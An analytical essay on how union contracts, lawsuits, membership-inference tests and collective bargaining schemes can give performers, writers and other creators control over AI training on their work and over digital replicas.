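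Continuing payments, such as Ethovox's revenue share, are fair to a performer whose work the company keeps using against her wishes, but they don't give her control and won't push the company to stop. Suppose the speech model cost $10 million to train, in 20 shards. Retraining after thirty scattered withdrawals would cost about $7.85 million. Paying each of the thirty performers $288 a year, as in the earlier Ethovox example, would cost $8,640 a year. A contract could set a higher rate after withdrawal, but the rate would have to be several hundred times higher to make retraining cheaper.

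A ban on new replica output gives Dana the most control, because it stops the company from making her voice say anything new. It would normally leave finished episodes alone, since deleting them would also hurt the other actors. The clause should ban the output itself and not just require the company to delete a file, because the company might recreate the voice from a short clip. It should also cover replicas that speak live, which the games contract exempts from actors' right to suspend consent during a strike.

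The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on them, during which people can opt out without giving a reason. It offers this safeguard as a way to reduce the effect on people whose data companies use without consent, but it would work just as well in a union contract, for people who have agreed. If the software company had to hold Dana's recordings for 60 days before training, she could talk to her agent and other performers in that time. If she changed her mind, the company would only have to delete the recordings.

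## Enforcement: who is bound and how a breach is found

A promise to wait 60 days before training protects a performer only if the company holding her recordings has made it and someone notices if the company starts early. Neither condition is likely to hold for the large AI developers, because most of them have signed no agreement with the unions in this field, and training leaves little trace outside a developer's own records.

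### Signatories and AI developers

The 2026 writers' contract lists the companies that the studios' association bargained for. The list WGA published includes Amazon Studios LLC and Apple Development LLC, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Many of the listed companies are named after a single show, such as Carnival Row Productions, LLC.

A contract binds the legal entity that signed it, so Amazon Studios' promises don't bind Amazon's AI business. The guild could ask the National Labor Relations Board to treat the two as a single employer. The Board would look at whether they share owners, managers, operations and control of labour relations. A film studio and a cloud-computing business probably share too little besides their owner to qualify.

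The AI companies that did sign, such as Replica Studios and Ethovox, needed performers to record in a studio. Unions usually make an outside company sign by keeping their members from working for it, but this doesn't threaten a developer that trains on scraped films and doesn't need to hire performers.

### Tilly Norwood

Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch comedian and technologist, created the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood with her production company, Particle6. The character first appeared in a comedy sketch in July 2025. That September, Van der Velden said talks with talent agencies were well advanced (Fortune, 2025).

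SAG-AFTRA answered that Tilly Norwood was "a character generated by a computer program" trained on the work of countless professional performers without their permission and without pay, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. It also reminded producers bound by its contracts that they must notify the union and bargain with it before using a synthetic performer.

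In reply, Van der Velden put the responsibility on the companies whose tools she had used. Celebitchy's *Creator of AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood* quotes her telling The Hollywood Reporter that those companies "need to pay for the data that they're training on". She added that a tool does not draw on one person's data unless the prompt asks for that person. In May 2026 she told de Jong (*Tilly Norwood*, 2026) that she hoped the AI companies had paid properly, but conceded that this was not always transparent. Tom's Guide's *I dug into how AI actress Tilly Norwood was trained* reported in July that Particle6 would not release the dataset. If outside companies did the training, Particle6 may not have it.

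Her account of the tools is roughly right, since a general model combines what it learned from many people. But it doesn't address the union's complaint that the model learned from performers' work at all, whether or not anyone can recognise them in the result.

The contract gave the union no way to test either claim. Particle6 is itself producing Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*, according to CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*. Unless Particle6 has signed the contract, it owes the union nothing. The union could forbid its own members to appear in the film, but that may have little effect on a company that can generate a lead actress.

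A signatory studio that cast Norwood would have to notify the union, bargain, and show that the character brought "significant additional value". But the studio might avoid the rule by involving a human performer, since a character with a human voice doesn't count as synthetic. TheWrap reported that Van der Velden "played" Norwood in a music video, and she told de Jong that her team sometimes layers the character over a real performance. A studio that worked this way could argue that it had hired a human for the role, though it would at least have to pay that person.

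The rule on synthetic performers doesn't cover where the training data came from. A studio could pass the value test with a character generated by a model whose developer trained it on pirated films.

Talent agencies put more pressure on Particle6, Norwood's maker, than the contract could. The agencies quickly refused to sign the character, according to TheWrap. Particle6 now presents Norwood as an "awareness project" and calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure, although work on the film continues.

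### What a union can ask to see

A union has much better access to a signatory's records because it can demand information relevant to its work. The 2026 writers' contract expressly preserves this right. The law presumes that information about members' own pay and conditions is relevant, but the guild would have to explain why it needs information about a licence between a studio and an AI company.

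The guild can't tell whether the notice clause required a studio to notify it unless it knows what the studio licensed, to whom and for what purpose. It could therefore ask for a list of every agreement since 2 May 2026 that gives an AI developer access to scripts. Otherwise the studio alone would decide whether a deal met the clause's six conditions. A studio may object that the terms are confidential, but it must then normally offer a compromise, such as redacted copies or inspection by an outside auditor.

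If the studio refuses to hand over its records, the guild has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. The Board can order disclosure but can't fine the studio, and appeals can take years. An arbitrator may act faster by assuming that the missing records would have hurt the studio's case.

The guild can also learn about breaches at the twice-yearly meetings on AI, which are subject to confidentiality agreements. It should make sure that those agreements let it use this information in a grievance, or it might know about a breach and be unable to prove it.

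Replicas are easier to track than training because the public can see or hear the result. In its 2024 bulletin on independent games, SAG-AFTRA told members that no technology let outsiders track replicas automatically. The employer had to describe how it ultimately used the replica and cooperate with the union in determining that use. Anyone who plays the game can compare the description with what the character does.

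### Training-data summaries

Companies that have signed no agreement still have to publish some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a summary of training content, which will mostly list the largest web sources. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the data include copyrighted works, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

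A writer won't be able to learn from either summary whether her script was in the data, but the summaries may be more useful against the studios. If a developer reports that it licensed film dialogue and no studio has sent the guild a notice, the guild can ask the studios about the license. This could help even more with the advertising contract, under which the union can inspect a producer's records only after a dispute is alleged. But a developer might write only that it licensed "content from media companies", and AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own.

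### Testing the model itself

Researchers have tried to get evidence of a breach from the model itself. A model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to the words of a document it trained on than to those of a similar document it didn't train on, and a membership test measures this difference.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent experiment. The researchers repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then compared their model with the official one, whose training data were identical except for the replaced passages. An outsider would not normally have such a closely matched model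 for comparison.

Researchers inserted some documents into the training data once and paired each with a document they left out. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training left a trace, but it was too faint to identify single documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of unused documents, the test detected 3.8% of the used ones, and a refined version detected 8.8%. Tests without a comparison model did little better than chance.

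Suppose a guild ran the 3.8% test on 10,000 scripts.

| Scripts the developer really used | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 | 100 | under 1% |
| 500 | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |

Repetition in the training data makes a work easier to detect. The share of scientific papers detected rose from 6% after one insertion to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though each figure is based on only about 100 pairs. A famous screenplay that appears on dozens of websites would therefore be easier to detect than an obscure one.

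Similar material is a harder problem. The model also gave higher probability to papers the researchers never inserted, apparently because it had trained on other papers in the same field. This increase was nearly twice the increase from insertion. A studio could similarly argue that a sitcom script scored highly because the developer had trained on other people's sitcoms.

Groups of documents give far better evidence than single documents. With the ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when they could compare the model only with an earlier published version. This suits a union, which can bring hundreds of members' scripts, while one writer has only a few. The union would still need similar scripts that the developer certainly hadn't used, perhaps drafts that never left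 their writers' computers. It would also need the model's word probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

A developer can weaken the tests further by paraphrasing the text before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tried nine tests on models trained on paraphrased text. The tests did much worse, and the researchers concluded that such tests are insufficient on their own for copyright disputes.

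Results for video look better. *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that writes a caption for a clip, asks the model to generate videos from the caption, and checks how closely and consistently they match the clip. Given one clip from the training data and one from outside it, the test ranked the training clip higher 97% of the time for one model and 83% for another. But the researchers chose models with public training data so they could check the answers, which excludes many commercial systems. Ranking two clips is also much easier than identifying a single training clip with few false alarms. In the OLMo experiment, the test that caught 3.8% of documents ranked pairs correctly 77% of the time.

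*Hearing the Whispers* (2026) distinguishes testing whether a company tuned a speech model on a particular recording from testing whether it used a particular speaker's voice at all. The difference matters under a contract because proof that a company had trained on Dana's voice would not show that it used the recordings she made for the animated series. It might have used a podcast instead.

### What a test result is worth to an arbitrator

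In contract disputes, an arbitrator generally asks whether the union's account is more likely than not. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer trained on Rosa's leaked script, and then the test flags it. A flag is 3.8 times as likely for a used script as for an unused one, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3.8:4, or about 49%, and Rosa's union would still narrowly lose. Without a flag, the probability would have dropped only to about 19.5%, so a clean result would hardly help the developer.

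Even certain proof that a model was trained on a script would not prove a breach. The writers' clause concerns a studio that grants a licence, and the developer might have copied the script from a fan site, so the union also has to show that the studio licensed the script to the developer.

Hidden markers could make that connection. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes planting distinctive phrases or patterns in text before anyone trains on it. In its best-documented case, finding the marker multiplied the odds that training had occurred by 73, which would raise the arbitrator's estimate from 20% to about 95%. If the studio's archive copy carried a phrase that no other copy had, finding that phrase would also point to the archive as the source. But these figures come from simulations, not real models, and the method can't help with scripts already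 in circulation.

### What an arbitrator can order

The agreements offer several remedies, most of them for replicas and other visible products.

| Remedy | Where it exists | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay owed for a replica's work | Film, advertising and games contracts | The company does the counting |
| Damages above a human's pay | Film contract, for synthetic performers | No formula, and probably no order to recast the role |
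| Withdrawal of the product | Singers' contract with the labels; the Politico settlement | A label that acts promptly on a complaint owes nothing more |
| Deletion of a replica | Advertising contract; Narrativ | Leaves other models unchanged |
| Liability for a buyer's conduct, the nearest thing to an indemnity | Film contract | Covers sales, perhaps not licences |
| Suspension of replicas during a strike | Film and games contracts | Games companies can keep running live replicas already in a game |

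The writers' notice clause offers none of these. The advertisers' ban on training is stronger, but an arbitrator who found a breach would have to come up with a figure for damages. The parties could fix a sum per recording in advance, as copyright law does with its minimum of $750 per work, so the union would not have to prove how much a performer lost.

### Waiting until 2028 or 2030

A union that disagrees with an arbitrator's ruling generally can't strike over it until the contract ends. The advertising contract expires in March 2028, the games contract in October 2028, and the writers' and film actors' contracts in May and June 2030. AI could change a lot before these contracts end, since ChatGPT did not exist four years before the current writers' contract began.

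Long terms also protect the unions, because companies can't withdraw the replica rules mid-contract when cheaper technology makes them inconvenient. The contracts expire two months apart in 2030, so the studios may face both unions at once, as they did in 2023.

Contracts can give unions a way to apply some pressure in the meantime. The 2026 film contract does this for "vertical programs", short dramas made for phones. If studios begin making these on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, it can publish recommendations for performers to follow in their own negotiations, according to the Association of Talent Agents. The training clause provides no similar step if talks fail. A union could go further and ask for the right to reopen the AI terms, and to strike over them, after an agreed event such as the first large training licence.

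### Suing instead

A copyright owner can sue a developer that has signed no contract. A lawsuit also makes it easier to find out what happened, because a court can order the developer to produce its files, and an arbitrator has much less power to demand records from anyone outside the contract. Ertan and colleagues point out that the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rested on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical tests of the model.

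Only the owner can sue, however, and that is usually the studio or publisher. Actors whose recognisable face or voice was used to train a model might be able to sue for violation of their right of publicity, as Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review's *Support Artists Not Algorithms* notes, but they would have to show what the training data contained. In arbitration, the union can bring the claim for workers who aren't owners, though a member usually can't force it to.

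Neither arbitration nor a lawsuit is reliably fast. The Politico dispute took 21 months. The writers suing Anthropic settled in about a year, while Getty's London case against Stability AI took nearly three years and the Westlaw case took more than five to reach an appeal ruling. Lawsuits also cost far more. The Ankler doubts that studios struggling with debt could afford to fight AI companies worth half a trillion dollars.

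A copyright suit can also bring a larger award. Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,100 a book, and the authors did not have to prove any lost sales. But a defendant in a copyright case can argue fair use, which is not a defence to breach of contract.

One route can lead to the other. If a studio sues a developer and settles by selling the developer a licence to train on its scripts, the writers' contract may require the studio to notify the guild, which could then ask for a share of the fee.

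## Creators without a union: ways to extend the model

Most people whose work ends up in training data will never file a grievance or a lawsuit. They include book authors, illustrators, freelance journalists, and anyone who has posted a review or answered a question online. Unlike most screenwriters, authors and illustrators often own their copyright, but they have no union contract. In the United States, they could be sued for making a joint demand to a publisher.

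### Why book authors have an association

American antitrust law treats freelancers as small businesses, so illustrators who agree not to work for less than $5,000 a book may be colluding on price. Employees are exempt because the National Labor Relations Act gives them the right to bargain together, but the Act excludes independent contractors, as the Authors Guild's *FAQs on the Rights of Creators to Act Collectively* explains. The Authors Guild (2025) has over 17,000 members. It can advise them, lobby and go to court, but it cannot safely set a minimum price for AI training or call a boycott.

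Authors could bargain as employees, but their publishers would then own their books as works made for hire. Screenwriters accepted roughly that trade-off. The Authors Guild wants to avoid it, and its *Collective Bargaining* describes two bills the Guild has drafted. One would exempt freelance creators from the antitrust rules on bargaining. The other would add "professional freelance creators" to the labour Act without making them employees.

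Existing law may leave creators without a union more room to act together. The Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 protect labour disputes from antitrust claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied them to 37 jockeys who had refused to race, even though the jockeys were independent contractors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed that ruling in January 2025. The *Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity* distinguishes disputes over pay for labour, which can be exempt, from disputes over the price of a finished product. The FTC cites *Ring v. Spina*, a 1945 case about playwrights' contracts, as an example of the second kind.

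That distinction is a problem for AI licensing. Picture-book illustrators, for example, might be able to bargain jointly over fees for new commissions, and perhaps over an AI clause in them. But if they set a joint price for training on pictures they had already drawn, they would be selling rights in finished products.

Freelancers can't rely much on the FTC's statement, because it does not stop private companies from suing. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to issuing it days before a change of president. He became the agency's chairman soon afterwards. The Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* argues that the FTC's statement contradicts several Supreme Court rulings, including one against trial lawyers who jointly refused work to get higher fees.

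### What the EU allows

In the EU, too, self-employed people count as businesses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) describes when those who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour may still bargain together.

Some freelancers fall outside the ban on price-fixing because their position resembles an employee's. They include anyone who earns at least 50% of their work income from one customer, averaged over one or two years. If Priya earned €30,000 last year and €18,000 of it came from one publisher, she could join its other dependent illustrators in negotiating fees. Freelancers who do similar work alongside a company's staff also qualify, as do those who work through a platform that organises their jobs.

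If Priya earned the same amount from each of three publishers, she would fail the 50% test. The Commission would still not intervene if she and others bargained with a publisher that had a turnover above €2 million or at least ten staff. It also does not intervene against authors and performers who bargain under national rules that implement the 2019 copyright directive. In its example, freelance journalists jointly win a 20% rise in royalties from a newspaper publisher.

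Priya has never worked for an AI developer, however, and the general rules concern customers to whom freelancers provide services. They do not cover people who merely exploit assets, and a competition authority might see the licensing of old pictures that way. The passage on authors is more promising because it concerns licences, but it depends on what each country has enacted. It also excludes collecting societies, which a separate directive covers. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022) includes a plan to review the guidelines by 2030, which would be a good time to settle the point.

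### Statutes that copy contract terms

A legislature can give non-union workers some of what a union has won. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, does this for replicas. It applies to anyone who agrees to perform personal or professional services, and it makes a replica clause unenforceable if three things are all true:

- the clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
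- it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses;
- the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union whose contract covers replicas.

The second condition closely follows the actors' contract. But a clause is void only if all three conditions hold, so a vague clause can survive if a lawyer negotiated it. The statute sets no fee and no end date. Performers without a union also have to argue in court, rather than before an arbitrator, that a clause is void, and no union pays for their case.

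The federal NO FAKES bill would cover people who never signed a contract. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, it would give every individual a licensable property right in their voice and visual likeness. Individuals and companies would be liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The 2025 version also borrowed from the actors by limiting an adult's licence to ten years and requiring a reasonably specific description of the uses.

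The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the bill on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2026). *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that Senator Cruz alone blocked it on 30 September. Blackburn, its Republican sponsor, has long disagreed with Cruz over how to regulate AI.

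Neither measure would help Priya much. Both protect voices and likenesses, and a developer that trains on her pictures copies neither.

### Binding firms that did not sign

Some countries let the government extend a union contract to a whole industry. In 2012 French unions and an association of large film companies, including Gaumont and Pathé, agreed on minimum pay for film crews. The labour ministry extended the agreement to other producers the following year. Independent producers protested that they could no longer afford to make small films, and the rules eventually allowed lower pay on some low-budget productions.

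Germany's labour ministry can do something similar if both sides ask for it, the extension is in the public interest and a committee of employers and unions agrees. If it extended the AI terms of the German film agreement, producers outside the employers' association would also have to ask actors before using their replicas. This would keep those producers from undercutting the signatories, but it would not bind AI developers that train on the industry's work, because they are not film producers.

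American law has no general equivalent, but under a doctrine known as Parker immunity, states can sometimes replace competition with regulation if they supervise the result. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) suggests that states could use this doctrine to help people bargain over data. In 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a law of this kind for ride-hailing drivers. It lets the drivers, who are independent contractors, form unions and bargain with the companies, and a state official must approve the agreement. A state that tried this for AI training licences would also have to contend with federal copyright law, which leaves states little room to dictate how owners license their works.

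### Licences that cover people who never joined

An extended collective licence allows a collecting society that represents enough rights holders in a field to license all works of that kind by law, including those of non-members unless they object. The Nordic countries have used such licences for decades, including for broadcasting. The 2019 EU directive allows any member state to adopt them if the society treats non-members equally, publicises the licence and lets people exclude their works easily at any time.

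In November 2024 Spain's culture ministry proposed a decree that would have applied this method to the training of general-purpose AI models. Creators' groups objected that it would presume their consent, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025. In December 2025 a working paper from India's commerce ministry went further, proposing a compulsory licence that creators could not refuse. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and would pay a share of revenue to a central body.

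Supporters of extending the model to creators without a union can argue, as supporters of an opt-out do, that no developer could find and ask everyone. These creators would at least be owed payment, which the EU's opt-out rule for training does not require.

The two systems fit together badly, though. An EU developer can already train for free on works whose owners have not reserved their rights, so it mainly needs a licence for reserved works. If the extended licence covered those works, owners who had already objected once would have to object again to keep them out. A well-drafted law could treat a reservation as an objection to the licence too, but the society would then have much less to sell.

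Creators who don't belong to a collecting society may also miss out on payment. Under EU rules, a society that cannot find a rights holder may treat the money it owes them as undistributable after three years and use it for other purposes. Nonmembers are the hardest to find, so some of what their works earn could pay for services to members.

American class actions do something similar for past copying. A settlement binds everyone in the class who has not opted out, and Nguyen and Porter argue that such cases have "stepped into the breach" because Congress and regulators cannot keep up. But Anthropic's settlement with authors did not set a price for future training, whereas a licence would.

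### HarperCollins's offer to authors

In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked authors individually whether an AI company could train on their books. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported a fee of $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher, for a three-year licence. Other outlets gave the author's half, $2,500, a figure that the news agency AFP saw in a letter (Fortune, 2024). Bloomberg's source said the buyer was Microsoft, but HarperCollins did not name the company.

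The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* gives more of the terms. The AI's outputs could contain no more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text, and the AI company promised not to scrape pirate sites. An author would receive her share even if her book had not earned back its advance, the sum a publisher pays up front and recovers from royalties.

The publisher had to ask because a typical trade publishing contract covers books and excerpts and leaves other rights with the author. The Guild praised HarperCollins for recognising this, which some academic presses had not done. But it objected to the equal split and thought the publisher should keep only the equivalent of an agent's fee plus any real costs. At a 15% fee, the author would get $4,250.

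This was better consent than most union members get, because an author who refused lost only the fee, while an actor who declines a scan may lose the part. But the authors could not change the terms. Literary Hub reported that the writer Daniel Kibblesmith refused an offer in which he would have split the $2,500 evenly with his illustrator. According to the offer, several hundred authors had already agreed and individual negotiation was no longer possible.

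The offer also went to authors in other countries, including over 150 Australians, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024). Each author could refuse, and together they might have got a better price, but American authors who tried to bargain together would have run into antitrust law.

### Bargaining by data producers

Vincent and colleagues want to give that power to anyone who produces information, including scientists, journalists and people whose chats with AI systems are useful for training. They note that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright has kept the price up by restricting copying, but AI can extract much of the value in a text without copying the parts that copyright protects.

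They propose that producers hand the right to negotiate to organisations they call trusted data intermediaries. It would work roughly as follows:

1. People in a field pool their data in a joint venture and authorise it to bargain for them.
2. They publish and license their work in ways that stop developers from getting it without a deal.
3. Competition authorities confirm that the arrangement does not break antitrust law.
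4. Researchers estimate how much the data improves a model, so that the group can judge an offer.
5. The group negotiates pay, reporting and limits on how the developer may use the data.

The leverage comes from size, because one person's posts are worth almost nothing to a developer. A large pool might be worth a lot, especially if it keeps growing while other sources become unavailable. Vincent and colleagues add that developers would also benefit, because people with a stake in the result supply better data. That seems plausible for medical records or scientific measurements, but it is harder to see why a stake in a model would lead a novelist to write better novels.

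The second step is the weak one because a developer that cannot get one group's work will often find something similar elsewhere. As training data grows, each addition also tends to reduce model error by less than the last. If error were proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.3 (an invented exponent), an association that withheld a share of the data would raise error by a fraction of (1 − share)^−0.3 − 1.

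| Share of the data withheld | Rise in the model's error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 100% |

A group of illustrators has little bargaining power if it controls a twentieth of the world's illustrations, and a great deal if it controls nine-tenths. Growing the group is difficult because each refusal makes the remaining pictures more valuable, which tempts their owners to sell. Unions face the same problem and respond with fines and expulsion. An association of illustrators has no comparable way to stop people from selling their old work from home.

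American law may also let AI developers get around any boycott by book authors. If other courts follow Judge Alsup's ruling on scanned books, a developer can buy and scan a $25 hardback instead of paying for a $5,000 licence. The licence might still be worth buying for clean files and legal certainty, but the author could expect to gain little by refusing to sell one.

Creators who refuse to license their work for AI training have more leverage when developers can find only poor substitutes for it. A model cannot learn this morning's news from last year's articles, and no one else can license a particular actor's voice. Writers in a small language might be in a similar position. If Icelandic novelists and newspapers refused together, a developer that wanted good modern Icelandic text would have few other sources.

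### Who gains and who is bound

Even successful bargaining could favour people who are already doing well. HarperCollins offered its deal for selected titles, and nobody offered one to writers who had published only on their own blogs. Prices also favour rich developers. At $5,000 a title, 100,000 books would cost $500 million, which Google could pay but a university laboratory could not. Vincent and colleagues suggest that data pools could be free for everyone except the market leaders. That would answer this objection but bring in less money. They also acknowledge that organised producers might become a "labor cartel" that harms the market.

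Collective terms bind people who disagree with them. An illustrator may want to sell when the group has voted to refuse, or to refuse when it has voted to sell. An American union can bind her in either case. It owes her a duty of fair representation, but courts step in only if it acts arbitrarily, in bad faith or with discrimination. An extended collective licence lets her opt out if the group has voted to sell, provided she knows about the licence.

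The actors' rules on replicas suggest a fairer arrangement, in which the group sets minimum terms and each person decides whether to accept them. That protects anyone who wants to refuse. It would frustrate an illustrator who is willing to sell for less than the minimum, but allowing such sales would soon make the minimum ineffective.

Payments to ordinary internet users would be very small. Suppose AI developers paid $100 million a year into a fund. Split among the Authors Guild's 17,000 members, it would come to about $5,900 each. But if it were split among 100 million people whose posts, photos and reviews were in the training data, each would get $1, which is probably less than it would cost to find and pay them.

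A group of 100 million people would do better to bargain for things that need no individual payment, such as reports on how developers use its data or a ban on certain uses. It could also spend the money on a shared purpose, as the Music Performance Trust Fund does with contributions from record labels. Somebody would then have to choose that purpose for the whole group, and most of its members have never joined an organisation that could ask them.
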